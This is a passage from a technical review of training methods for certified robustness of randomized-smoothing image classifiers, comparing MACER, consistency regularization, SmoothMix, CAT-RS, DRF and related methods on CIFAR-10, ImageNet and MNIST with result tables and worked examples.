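The robustness loss reaches zero at ξ = 8, which is a soft radius of 4σ, or 1.0 at σ = 0.25. This is slightly more than the largest radius CERTIFY can return with its standard number of samples, so if q_y were the true average over the noise, the loss would rarely reach zero.

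In training, the robustness loss is zero more often, because q_y is computed from only 16 noisy copies. With β = 16 and two classes, q_y reaches 0.99997 if the correct class leads by just 0.65 in the raw scores on every copy. A network that is right on 99% of noisy copies classifies all 16 correctly in 85% of draws. The loss can then be zero for an image whose true radius is far below the target.

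### What the robustness loss leaves out

An image that the averaged prediction gets wrong has no robustness loss, so only cross-entropy pushes the network to correct it. This follows from how Zhai and colleagues split the error, since a misclassified image has no radius to enlarge. The total loss is therefore discontinuous. In the table, it jumps from 0.8 to 12.5 when an image goes from narrowly wrong to narrowly right. Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss, so the jump doesn't push images back across the boundary. But the loss can rise when the network gets more images right, which makes its value a poor measure of progress.

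The training radius also differs from the certified one. MACER trains the soft smoothed classifier, but Zhai and colleagues certified the one that counts votes. As with SmoothAdv, the approximation leaves the certificates valid. It only means that training maximises a somewhat different quantity, and the error can go either way. Consider two classes with β = 1:

- If every noisy copy gives the correct class a probability of 0.51, it wins all the votes, but q_y is 0.51 and the soft radius is close to zero.
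- If 60% of the copies give it a probability of 1 and the rest 0.49, it wins 60% of the votes, but q_y is about 0.80. At σ = 0.25, the soft radius is 0.21 and the radius for counted votes only 0.06.

Jeong and Shin object to this approximation in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*. A large radius requires the right answer on nearly every noisy copy, but a classifier can achieve this with only moderate confidence. A loss based on average probabilities rules out such classifiers and favours very high confidence. On a test image of a handwritten digit, they found that MACER's raw scores had a much wider range than those of other methods.

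Another mismatch is that MACER trains on the two-probability radius, while CERTIFY uses the simpler form, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which does not depend on the runner-up's probability. In the worked example, if the runner-up's probability fell from 0.15 to 0.10, with the difference going to other wrong classes, the soft radius would rise from 0.23 to 0.27, but the simpler form would stay at 0.21.

Certifying the soft classifier instead would avoid the vote-counting mismatch. Zhai and colleagues tried this on nine CIFAR-10 networks, but counting votes always gave larger radii. Part of the reason is that confidence bounds for averages of arbitrary numbers between 0 and 1 are looser than the Clopper–Pearson interval for counts. Even if all 100,000 copies gave a probability of exactly 1, the tighter of the two bounds they considered would certify a radius of only about 3.57σ.

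### The results of 2020

Zhai and colleagues used the same architectures as the earlier work. For SmoothAdv, they chose the released CIFAR-10 network with the largest average certified radius (ACR) at each noise level. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at each radius r.

| σ | Training | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 | r = 1.5 | r = 1.75 | r = 2 | r = 2.25 | ACR |
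|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian | 75 | 60 | 43 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.416 |
| 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 74 | 67 | 57 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.538 |
| 0.25 | MACER | 81 | 71 | 59 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.556 |
| 0.5 | Gaussian | 65 | 54 | 41 | 32 | 23 | 15 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.491 |
| 0.5 | SmoothAdv | 50 | 46 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 | 29 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0.709 |
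| 0.5 | MACER | 66 | 60 | 53 | 46 | 38 | 29 | 19 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.726 |
| 1.0 | Gaussian | 47 | 39 | 34 | 28 | 21 | 17 | 14 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0.458 |
| 1.0 | SmoothAdv | 45 | 41 | 38 | 35 | 32 | 28 | 25 | 22 | 19 | 17 | 0.787 |
| 1.0 | MACER | 45 | 41 | 38 | 35 | 32 | 29 | 25 | 22 | 18 | 16 | 0.792 |

The ImageNet results follow a similar pattern.

| σ | Training | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | ACR |
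|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.470 |
| 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 65 | 56 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.528 |
| 0.25 | MACER | 68 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.544 |
| 0.5 | Gaussian | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.720 |
| 0.5 | SmoothAdv | 54 | 49 | 43 | 37 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.815 |
| 0.5 | MACER | 64 | 53 | 43 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.831 |
| 1.0 | Gaussian | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 | 0.863 |
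| 1.0 | SmoothAdv | 40 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 27 | 25 | 20 | 1.003 |
| 1.0 | MACER | 48 | 43 | 36 | 30 | 25 | 18 | 14 | 1.008 |

In these tests MACER matched or beat Gaussian training at almost every radius, and it had the largest ACR at every noise level. It also took less time to train than SmoothAdv. But its lead over SmoothAdv in ACR comes from small radii. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, it certified 43% of the images at radius 0.75, against 47% for SmoothAdv. At σ = 0.5 it fell behind from radius 1.25 onwards, and at 1.75 it certified about half as many images as SmoothAdv. On ImageNet it certified fewer images than SmoothAdv at radius 1.5 for σ = 0.5 and from radius 2.0 onwards for σ = 1.

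MACER is built to maximise the radius but does worse than SmoothAdv at large radii, probably because random noise rarely exposes the remaining errors. To certify a radius of 1.75 at σ = 0.5, the correct class needs about 99.98% of the votes, which allows one wrong vote in roughly 4,300. At that rate, training with 16 noisy copies per image and 440 passes through the data would produce fewer than two errors per image. SmoothAdv's attack moves the image to a place where errors are more common.

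### Later evaluations of the same networks

The lead in ACR that Zhai and colleagues reported for MACER on CIFAR-10 does not hold on the full test set. Jeong and Shin found that the official code tested only 500 consecutive images, and they recertified the released networks on all 10,000.

| σ | MACER, 2020 paper | SmoothAdv, 2020 paper | MACER, full test set | SmoothAdv, full test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
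| 0.25 | 0.556 | 0.538 | 0.531 | 0.544 |
| 0.5 | 0.726 | 0.709 | 0.691 | 0.717 |
| 1.0 | 0.792 | 0.787 | 0.744 | 0.785 |

With 500 images, the standard error of an ACR at σ = 0.25 is roughly 0.015, about the size of the original lead. On the full test set, SmoothAdv is ahead at every noise level, and it also ranks higher in the 2025 rerun by Sun and colleagues. At σ = 0.25, MACER still has better clean accuracy (79.5% against 73.4%), but SmoothAdv now leads from radius 0.5 upward instead of from 0.75.

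These SmoothAdv networks are the best of hundreds. Jeong and Shin also tested one SmoothAdv configuration with an attack size of 1 at every noise level. Its ACR was 0.689 at σ = 0.5, practically the same as MACER's, and 0.682 at σ = 1, clearly below MACER's. So MACER is competitive with SmoothAdv when the attack isn't tuned for each noise level, although Zhai and colleagues did tune MACER's λ.

Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2023) retrained MACER in *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing*. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, it did worse than SmoothAdv at σ = 0.25 and 0.5 and slightly better at σ = 1. On ImageNet, its ACR was 0.438, 0.628 and 0.634 at the three noise levels. These values are lower than Gaussian training's, which suggests that the published settings did not transfer to their setup.

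Liu and colleagues then combined the two methods. Their AdvMacer runs SmoothAdv's attack and then computes both terms of MACER's loss at the attacked image. On CIFAR-10, its ACR was 0.554, 0.742 and 0.794 at the three noise levels, compared with 0.541, 0.735 and 0.758 for SmoothAdv with the same attack settings. The gain is small at the two lower noise levels, so the radius term adds little there once training includes an attack.

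### Which parts of the method matter

Zhai and colleagues varied each setting separately on CIFAR-10. Varying λ, the weight of the robustness loss, shows most clearly what that loss contributes. Accuracies are in per cent.

| λ | Clean, σ = 0.25 | Radius 0.75, σ = 0.25 | ACR, σ = 0.25 | Clean, σ = 0.5 | Radius 1.5, σ = 0.5 | ACR, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 | 32 | 0.488 | 69 | 6 | 0.515 |
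| 1 | 81 | 35 | 0.516 | 68 | 15 | 0.662 |
| 2 | 81 | 36 | 0.523 | 70 | 18 | 0.709 |
| 4 | 82 | 41 | 0.540 | 66 | 19 | 0.726 |
| 8 | 80 | 43 | 0.550 | 62 | 21 | 0.700 |
| 16 | 78 | 46 | 0.550 | 60 | 21 | 0.711 |

The row for λ = 0 gives results without the robustness loss but with the 16 noisy copies and the longer training. At σ = 0.25, these two changes alone raise the ACR from 0.416 with Gaussian training to 0.488, and the robustness loss raises it by a similar amount, to 0.556 at λ = 12. About half the improvement at this noise level therefore comes from the extra copies and longer training rather than from maximising the radius. At σ = 0.5, the robustness loss accounts for much more of the improvement, 0.211 of the total gain of 0.235.

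Increasing λ trades clean accuracy for larger radii, but only up to a point. At σ = 0.5, raising λ from 4 to 16 lowers clean accuracy by six points and raises certified accuracy at radius 1.5 by two. SmoothAdv certified 29% at that radius. Differences of one or two points are within the sampling error, assuming these runs used the same 500 images.

The number of noisy copies, k, has a large effect. With λ fixed at 12, reducing k from 16 to 1 lowers the ACR from 0.556 to 0.448 at σ = 0.25 and from 0.712 to 0.306 at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.5, clean accuracy also drops to 36%, far below that of Gaussian training. With only one copy, the robustness loss cannot measure whether copies agree, so it can only make the network more confident on that copy.

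Processing many noisy copies takes a lot of computation. In *Simpler Certified Radius Maximization by Propagating Covariances*, Zhen, Chakraborty and Singh (2021) avoided sampling during training by treating the noise as approximately Gaussian inside the network and tracking its mean and covariance from layer to layer. At the output, a closed formula gives the probability that the correct class outscores the runner-up, and gradient descent can use this formula without softmax averages. Training was faster than with MACER, but accuracy was slightly lower.

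A low hinge target limits the radii that MACER can achieve. At σ = 0.25, γ = 2 corresponds to a target radius of 0.25, and certified accuracy at radius 0.75 is only 26%, compared with 43% for γ = 8. Raising γ from 8 to 16 lowers clean accuracy from 81% to 75% and barely changes certified accuracy at radius 0.75. If the hinge loss never reached zero at γ = 8, raising γ would only add a constant to the loss and leave the gradient unchanged. Clean accuracy declines steadily between these two settings, which suggests that the hinge loss does reach zero for some training images.

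MACER is least sensitive to β. For β between 2 and 32, the ACR stays between 0.534 and 0.556 at σ = 0.25 and between 0.703 and 0.719 at σ = 0.5. At β = 64, it falls to 0.517 and 0.579, respectively. A softmax that sharp is almost a hard vote count, so its gradient is nearly zero on most noisy copies and very large on the few near a decision boundary.

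## Training noisy copies to agree, and later adversarial methods

SmoothAdv and MACER both use the averaged softmax probability as a stand-in for the share of votes, but an average can hide disagreement between noisy copies. Suppose there are two classes, and the correct one gets a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.3 on another. The average is 0.6, the same as for two correct votes at 0.6 each, but here one of the votes is wrong. In 2020, Jeong and Shin proposed consistency regularization, which penalises this disagreement and needs no attack. The later methods SmoothMix, CAT-RS and DRF use adversarial training again but change how far the attack goes, which images it applies to, or what label the attacked image gets.

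### The consistency loss

For each training image with correct class y, the method draws m noisy copies. Let F_i be the softmax output on copy i, F_i,y the probability it gives to class y, and F̄ the mean of the m outputs. The loss is

(1/m) Σ [−log F_i,y + λ · KL(F̄ ‖ F_i)] + 0.5 · H(F̄)

The first term is the cross-entropy used in Gaussian training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. H is the entropy, which is largest when all classes are equally likely. The weight λ sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. The table shows the first two terms for two classes and two noisy copies, with λ = 10. The entropy term is about 0.3 in every row.

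| Correct-class probabilities | Correct votes | Cross-entropy | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 2 of 2 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 1 of 2 | 0.65 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 2 of 2 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

Cross-entropy is nearly the same for the first two rows, but the consistency penalty is clearly different. In the third row, the penalty also applies to differences in confidence that don't lose any votes.

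Jeong and Shin justify the penalty by splitting the certified error as MACER does. If the network gives the same output on every noisy copy, p_A is 1, and a correctly classified image meets any target radius. Identical outputs are not necessary for a large radius, however, because the network can predict the same class on every copy with varying confidence.

A simple model shows why reducing the variation raises p_A. The margin is the network's raw score for the correct class minus its raw score for the strongest wrong class. If the margin is normally distributed over the noise, with mean μ and standard deviation s, then p_A = Φ(μ/s) and the certified radius is σμ/s. With σ = 0.5, μ = 2 and s = 1.56, p_A is 0.9 and the radius is 0.64. Reducing s to 1 raises p_A to 0.977 and the radius to 1.0, with the same average margin. Multiplying all the raw scores by a positive constant leaves p_A and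 the radius unchanged, because μ and s grow together. This fits Jeong and Shin's observation on a handwritten digit that their network was less confident than the others but more consistent.

Agreement alone doesn't make a classifier accurate, because a network that ignores its input gives the same prediction for every noisy copy. On MNIST with λ = 40, Jeong and Shin often obtained classifiers that certified the largest possible radius for every image while their accuracy fell to chance level. A network can also make its predictions agree by giving every class nearly the same probability, which the entropy term discourages. When Jeong and Shin tried the divergence without this term, or a squared difference between two copies, large weights on either penalty often pushed the predictions towards equal probabilities.

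### Why two noisy copies are enough

The penalty requires at least two noisy copies, because with only one, the mean equals the prediction on that copy and the penalty is always zero. On MNIST, Jeong and Shin found almost no difference between two, four and eight copies, except that more copies helped slightly at σ = 1.

Two noisy copies are enough to estimate how much the predictions vary under noise. For two classes and small differences, KL(F̄ ‖ F_i) is roughly proportional to the squared distance between the mean prediction F̄ and the prediction F_i on one copy. The average squared distance of m samples from their own mean is, in expectation, (m − 1)/m times the true variance. This is half the variance for two copies and seven eighths for eight, so a larger λ compensates for using only two. The estimate from two copies is noisier, but training averages it over many images and many passes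 through the data.

The penalty also helps when p_A is high and random noise rarely exposes errors. At p_A = 0.99, the network assigns two noisy copies to different classes only about 2% of the time, but its confidence differs between them on almost every draw. Training can therefore use copies that the network already classifies correctly to narrow the spread of the margin, which reduces errors in the tail.

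### Stability training, an earlier relative

Li and colleagues had earlier used a similar penalty under the name stability training. Their loss compares the prediction on a noisy copy with the prediction on the clean image:

CE(F(x), y) + λ · CE(F(x), F(x + noise))

CE is the cross-entropy between a prediction and a target. The network has to classify the clean image correctly and then match that prediction under noise. Jeong and Shin argue that performing well on both clean and noisy images is harder than on noisy images alone. Classifying the clean image also brings no direct benefit, since that image lies far from the noisy copies that decide the vote.

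In later tests, stability training performed about as well as Gaussian training. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (Jeong, Kim and Shin, 2022) reports average certified radii on CIFAR-10 of 0.420, 0.531 and 0.514 for stability training at noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, compared with 0.424, 0.525 and 0.511 for Gaussian training.

### What consistency regularization achieved

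The same comparison shows a large gain for consistency regularization with two noisy copies. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| σ | Training | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian | 76.6 | 61.2 | 42.2 | 25.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.424 |
| 0.25 | Consistency | 75.8 | 67.6 | 58.1 | 46.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.552 |
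| 0.5 | Gaussian | 65.7 | 54.9 | 42.8 | 32.5 | 22.0 | 8.3 | 0 | 0.525 |
| 0.5 | Consistency | 64.3 | 57.5 | 50.6 | 43.2 | 36.2 | 22.8 | 0 | 0.720 |
| 1.0 | Gaussian | 47.1 | 40.9 | 33.8 | 27.7 | 22.1 | 13.3 | 6.6 | 0.511 |
| 1.0 | Consistency | 46.3 | 42.2 | 38.1 | 34.3 | 30.0 | 22.9 | 16.6 | 0.756 |

Clean accuracy falls by about one point, but certified accuracy at radius 1.5 nearly triples at σ = 0.5. Some of the gain at small radii may come from using a second noisy copy, because Gaussian training also improves with more copies.

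Consistency regularization does about as well as the best of Salman and colleagues' SmoothAdv networks at σ = 0.25 and 0.5, but worse at σ = 1. It can also be combined with SmoothAdv by computing the penalty at the attacked image. Jeong and Shin report that this combination raised SmoothAdv's ACR from 0.785 to 0.816 at σ = 1.

An earlier version of the paper reports that, on ImageNet, the penalty raised the ACR from 0.733 to 0.809 at σ = 0.5 and from 0.875 to 1.008 at σ = 1. SmoothAdv was slightly ahead, with 0.825 and 1.040. That version also tested the method on two other CIFAR-10 networks at σ = 0.5, without retuning λ. The consistency-trained networks had an ACR of 0.699 and 0.679, against 0.692 and 0.671 for SmoothAdv with standard settings. The SmoothAdv settings that worked best for the original 110-layer network did worse, at 0.682 and 0.659, so part of SmoothAdv's tuned performance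 did not carry over to these two architectures.

### Averaging several networks

Ensembles also reduce the variation in predictions across noisy copies, without a new training loss. An ensemble runs several networks on each noisy copy and counts their combined output as one vote. In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) attribute the benefit to this lower variance, which matters most for images close to a decision boundary.

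In the margin model above, averaging k networks leaves the mean margin unchanged but reduces its standard deviation from s to

s · √(c + (1 − c)/k)

Here c is the correlation between the fluctuations of any two networks. If c is 0.7, three networks increase the radius by about 12% and ten by about 17%. Adding more networks can't raise the increase above 20%, because some of the same noise makes the input hard for all of them to classify.

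Horváth and colleagues found that ensembles of 3 to 10 networks had an ACR 5% to 21% higher than their strongest member's. The best ensembles reached 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet. Every vote requires running all the networks, which adds computation to each certification.

A more recent ensemble method, *CEAR* (2026), adds Gaussian noise of varying strength during training. On all three datasets tested, certified accuracy fell more slowly as the radius increased than it did without the varying noise. In one comparison, certified accuracy beyond a radius of 2.0 was about 25% for one version of the ensemble and close to zero for its counterpart.

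### SmoothMix: lowering confidence along the attack path

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021) started from a different fault in *SmoothMix*. They attacked a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier at σ = 0.5 and allowed the attack to move the input much further than usual. The table gives the average percentage of votes for the correct class and for the strongest wrong class.

| Maximum distance of the attack | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
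|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class | 66.4 | 24.3 | 14.2 | 11.3 | 10.7 |
| Strongest wrong class | 24.2 | 59.5 | 71.8 | 78.5 | 82.0 |

The classifier assigns high confidence to the wrong class on the attacked images. Some of these images look like another class, but others have lost the features of their own class and contain nothing that justifies a confident prediction.

High confidence in a wrong class nearby can limit the certified radius of the original image. The attacked image has its own certified ball, where the smoothed classifier returns the wrong class, and the two images' balls cannot overlap. This restriction is weak by itself. With 82% of the votes at σ = 0.5, the wrong class has a radius of 0.46. If the two images are a distance of 5 apart, the original could still have a radius of about 4.5, far more than CERTIFY can return. Jeong, Park and colleagues therefore treat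 the harm from over-confidence as a hypothesis, which they test by training the network to be less confident along the path.

To do this, they adapted mixup, a technique that trains a network on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportions.

1. Draw m noise samples and average the network's predictions on the noisy copies of the original image.
2. Take T attack steps that increase the loss of the averaged prediction, as in SmoothAdv. Each step has a fixed length α, and no step moves the image back into a ball.
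3. Draw a mixing ratio t between 0 and ½. Move the original image by the fraction t towards the attacked image.
4. Blend the label in the same ratio, giving weight 1 − t to the averaged prediction from step 1 and weight t to a uniform label, in which all classes are equally likely.
5. Update the weights to reduce the cross-entropy on noisy copies of the original image, plus a multiple of the cross-entropy on noisy copies of the mixed image.

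For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, m is 2, T is 4 and α is 1, so the attack can move the image up to 4 from the original, and the mixed image lies at most 2 away. Suppose the averaged prediction gives the correct class 0.80 and t is 0.4. The new label gives that class 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. SmoothMix's labels thus become less confident with distance but still give the network's original prediction the highest probability. SmoothAdv instead trains the network to give the attacked image its original label with full confidence, however far the attack went.

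The ratio stops at ½ because a distant attacked image may still show its original class, and a uniform label would then be wrong. An optional one-step adversary variant replaces the original image in step 5 with the image after the first attack step. This adds a mild form of SmoothAdv without a second attack.

| σ | Training | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
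| 0.25 | SmoothMix | 77.1 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.553 |
| 0.25 | With one-step adversary | 74.2 | 57.4 | 47.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.548 |
| 0.5 | SmoothMix | 65.0 | 49.2 | 41.2 | 34.5 | 23.5 | 18.1 | 0.715 |
| 0.5 | With one-step adversary | 61.8 | 49.5 | 43.3 | 37.2 | 25.7 | 19.8 | 0.737 |

On CIFAR-10, SmoothMix is roughly level with consistency regularization, a simpler method. Jeong, Park and colleagues emphasise that SmoothMix raises ACR from 0.720 to 0.737 at σ = 0.5. But it reaches only 0.715 without the one-step adversary borrowed from SmoothAdv, so its lead depends on that adversary. The earlier version of Jeong and Shin's paper also reports 0.737 for consistency regularization with a larger weight, although with lower clean accuracy (59.0%).

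The advantage is clearer on MNIST at large radii. At σ = 1, SmoothMix with the one-step adversary certified 22.4% of the digits at radius 2.75, compared with 12.1% for SmoothAdv and 10.7% for consistency regularization. Its clean accuracy was 93.3%, lower than SmoothAdv's 95.8%.

Further tests on MNIST support two of the design choices. Training with the attack restricted to a ball of radius 2, 4, 6 or 8 still improved on Gaussian training, but the unrestricted attack worked best. With the total distance αT fixed at 8, the number of attack steps hardly mattered, and even a single step lowered the ACR only slightly.

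### CAT-RS: different losses for easy and hard images

The methods described so far apply the same loss to every correctly classified image. Jeong, Kim and Shin argue that this is wasteful. For some images, some of the noise hides the features that distinguish the class, and a network can classify those noisy copies correctly only by memorising them. For images the network already classifies almost perfectly, ordinary noise rarely produces a mistake to learn from. Their method, CAT-RS (confidence-aware training for randomized smoothing), adjusts the loss for each image according to the share of its noisy copies that the network classifies correctly.

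The standard setting on CIFAR-10 is four noisy copies per image, but the steps are easier to follow with eight.

1. Draw eight noisy copies and count how many the network classifies correctly. Suppose it gets six right, so the estimated probability of the correct class is 0.75.
2. Draw a random number K from the binomial distribution with eight trials and success probability 0.75. This is the number of heads in eight tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. If K is 0, set it to 1.
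3. Sort the eight cross-entropy losses and keep the K smallest. Suppose they are 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 1.5 and 2.8, and K is 6. The kept losses add up to 1.65, and dividing by eight gives 0.21. Gaussian training would use all eight losses, with an average of 0.74, most of it from the last two copies.
4. Starting from each noisy copy, search within a distance of 1 for the point where the prediction differs most from a target label. Take the worst of the eight results.
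5. If K is 8, add this worst-case loss, multiplied by a weight λ. Otherwise leave it out.

K equals 8 in about 10% of draws when six of the eight copies are correct, in 34% when seven are, and in every draw when all eight are. The random draw makes a sharp rule gradual, although the estimate is crude. An image with a true probability of 0.99 gets the worst-case loss about 95% of the time. An image with a true probability of 0.5 gets it about 3% of the time with eight copies and 17% with four.

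The lower limit of 1 on K keeps training from stalling. Early on, the network gets most noisy copies wrong, and without the limit many images would contribute no loss. On ImageNet, where an untrained network classifies only one image in a thousand correctly, Jeong, Kim and Shin replace the estimate in step 1 with one from a separate network trained on Gaussian noise.

That separate network also supplies the target label in step 4. The label is the network's vote shares over many noisy copies at σ = 0.25, so an ambiguous image gets a less confident target. This borrows from consistency regularization, since a target below full confidence lets the predictions on different copies converge to the same value.

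SmoothAdv's attack looks for one shift of the image that harms all noisy copies together, while CAT-RS perturbs the noise in each copy separately and so does not need the averaged softmax probability. CAT-RS then rescales the perturbed noise to the mean and standard deviation of the original noise, so that it still resembles a Gaussian sample.

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | ACR |
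|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 76.3 | 58.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.562 |
| 0.5 | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.757 |
| 1.0 | 43.2 | 37.2 | 31.0 | 24.9 | 19.3 | 14.2 | 0.815 |

On CIFAR-10, CAT-RS had the highest ACR at every noise level in its paper's comparison. At σ = 1, it was well ahead of SmoothMix (0.773) and consistency regularization (0.756). The comparison left out consistency regularization combined with SmoothAdv, for which Jeong and Shin had already reported 0.816.

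On 500 ImageNet images at σ = 1, CAT-RS had an ACR of 1.071, against 1.047 for SmoothMix and 1.040 for SmoothAdv. It classified 44% of the images correctly, the same as Gaussian training, while SmoothAdv classified 40% correctly. From radius 2.0 to 3.0, the certified accuracies of CAT-RS and SmoothAdv were within one percentage point of each other, so the gain is mostly at small radii.

Jeong, Kim and Shin also tested their networks on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images with fog, blur and other corruptions. At σ = 0.25, CAT-RS averaged 70.1% accuracy across 15 types of corruption, against 68.8% for MACER, 64.4% for Gaussian training and 63.7% for SmoothAdv. Since SmoothAdv did no better than Gaussian training, training against worst-case noise alone evidently does not improve accuracy on corrupted images. Jeong, Kim and Shin attribute CAT-RS's improvement to adjusting the loss for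 each image.

CAT-RS deliberately gives difficult images less weight. Step 3 divides by the total number of copies rather than the number kept, so an image with one correct copy out of eight typically contributes only one or two small losses. This suits the ACR, which Sun and colleagues criticise for favouring easy images.

Later work applies the idea to networks that classify denoised images. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) uses a classifier's confidence to detect images that the denoiser has turned into something else, and excludes them from fine-tuning. The fine-tuning updates only about 1% of the classifier's parameters.

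### DRF: one attack budget for the whole dataset

SmoothAdv limits the attack to the same maximum distance ε for every image. *DRF* (Wang, Zhou and Liu, 2024) replaces this pointwise adversary with a distributional one, which may move some images further than ε as long as the average distance stays within ε. Formally, the adversary chooses a new distribution of images within a Wasserstein distance of ε from the original. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance one must move the points of one distribution to obtain the other.

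For example, an attacker might have two images and an average budget of 1 per image. The loss rises by 0.2 per unit of distance at the first image, and by 1.0 per unit at the second until it levels off at a distance of 2. A pointwise attack moves each image by 1 and raises the total loss by 1.2. A distributional attack moves only the second image, by 2, and raises the total loss by 2.0.

Searching over all distributions is impossible in practice, but the problem has an equivalent form with a price ρ per unit of distance. For a given network, the worst average loss equals

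min over ρ ≥ 0 of { ρε + E[ max over x′ of (loss(x′) − ρ‖x′ − x‖) ] }

The loss here is averaged over Gaussian noise. Each image now has its own attack, which continues as long as the loss rises by more than ρ per unit of distance. In the example, any ρ between 0.2 and 1.0 produces the distributional attack. Wang and colleagues proved this equivalence for the smoothed loss and showed that SmoothAdv, with or without consistency regularization, is a special case of the framework.

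Training alternates between the network and the price:

1. Attack each image by gradient ascent on the loss of the averaged prediction. Instead of cutting the perturbation off at ε, pull the image back towards the original with a strength that depends on ρ.
2. Update the network's weights at the attacked images, with the loss of SmoothAdv or of consistency regularization.
3. Compare the average distance of the attacked images with ε. Raise ρ if the average is larger and lower it if the average is smaller.

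With ε = 1 and a learning rate of 0.02, an average distance of 1.3 raises the price by 0.006.

The measured gain is small. The table gives the ACR on MNIST.

| σ | SmoothAdv | SmoothAdv with DRF | SmoothAdv and consistency | SmoothAdv and consistency with DRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.932 | 0.933 | 0.932 | 0.933 |
| 0.5 | 1.688 | 1.693 | 1.692 | 1.697 |
| 1.0 | 1.776 | 1.788 | 1.818 | 1.824 |

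The largest improvement, 0.012 or 0.7%, is probably real, because MNIST results for SmoothAdv at σ = 1 vary by only about 0.002 between training runs. Most of the improvement comes from large radii. At radius 2.75, certified accuracy rose from 12.0% to 13.8%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.1 points.

It is less certain that the distributional adversary caused the gain. Wang and colleagues found that a higher starting penalty improves clean accuracy but lowers the ACR, and that the choice of starting penalty changed the ACR by several times the 0.012 gain. If training always found the best penalty, the starting value should matter little. Part of the gain may therefore come from a better overall attack strength, which tuning ε in SmoothAdv could also provide.

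### Matching images across noise levels

In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) use a training loss that penalizes disagreement between copies of an image with different amounts of noise. They took the idea from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. Consistency regularization compares copies at a single noise level, all of which may be hard to recognise. The newer loss links each very noisy copy to a slightly cleaner one, that copy to an even cleaner one, and so on down to the clean image.

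Training has two stages. The first, pre-training, uses no class labels:

1. Choose two neighbouring noise levels, t₁ > t₂, and draw one Gaussian noise sample. Add it to the image at both strengths, so the two copies differ only in how strong the noise is.
2. Run the network on both copies to get their representations, the lists of numbers from which a final layer will later predict the class.
3. Adjust the network so that the noisier copy's representation moves closer to that of the cleaner copy and away from those of other images in the batch. The cleaner copy serves as a fixed target in this step.
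4. Apply a similar loss to two differently cropped or recoloured versions of the clean image.

For image i in a batch, the loss in step 3 is

−log( exp(s_ii/0.2) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/0.2) )

Here s_ij is the cosine similarity between the noisier copy of image i and the cleaner copy of image j. It is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. In a batch of four, a similarity of 0.9 to the cleaner copy of the same image and 0.1 to each of the others gives a loss of 0.05. If the 0.9 drops to 0.5, the loss rises to 0.34. The comparison with other images prevents the network from reaching perfect agreement by giving every image the same representation. Lei and colleagues found that the loss in step 4 was also needed, because without it the network tends to rely on trivial features.

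In the second stage, they add a final layer and fine-tune the whole network on labelled noisy images, with an extra loss term that rewards consistent predictions at the same noise level. The finished network classifies a noisy image in a single pass and is used as an ordinary base classifier, so the standard certificate applies.

On ImageNet, Lei and colleagues report certified accuracy 5.3% higher on average than an earlier method that denoises each image with a diffusion model, and up to 11.6% higher at large radii. Certification also took much less computation. The average improvement over Gaussian training, SmoothAdv, MACER, consistency regularization and SmoothMix was 8.48%.

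These gains are much larger than the differences among SmoothAdv, SmoothMix and CAT-RS, but they do not come from the loss alone. The method adds a long pre-training stage and uses a transformer that receives the noise level as an input, while the older methods trained a ResNet-50 from scratch. Lei and colleagues found that certified accuracy kept rising with larger models and batches, without levelling off. Separating the effect of the new loss from that of scale would require testing the older losses with the same architecture and training budget.

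## Gains on easy images and losses on hard ones

Researchers have ranked most of these training methods by average certified radius (ACR), a practice that Sun and colleagues argued against at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. A useless classifier can have a high ACR, and the methods that raise ACR tend to classify fewer images correctly than Gaussian training does.

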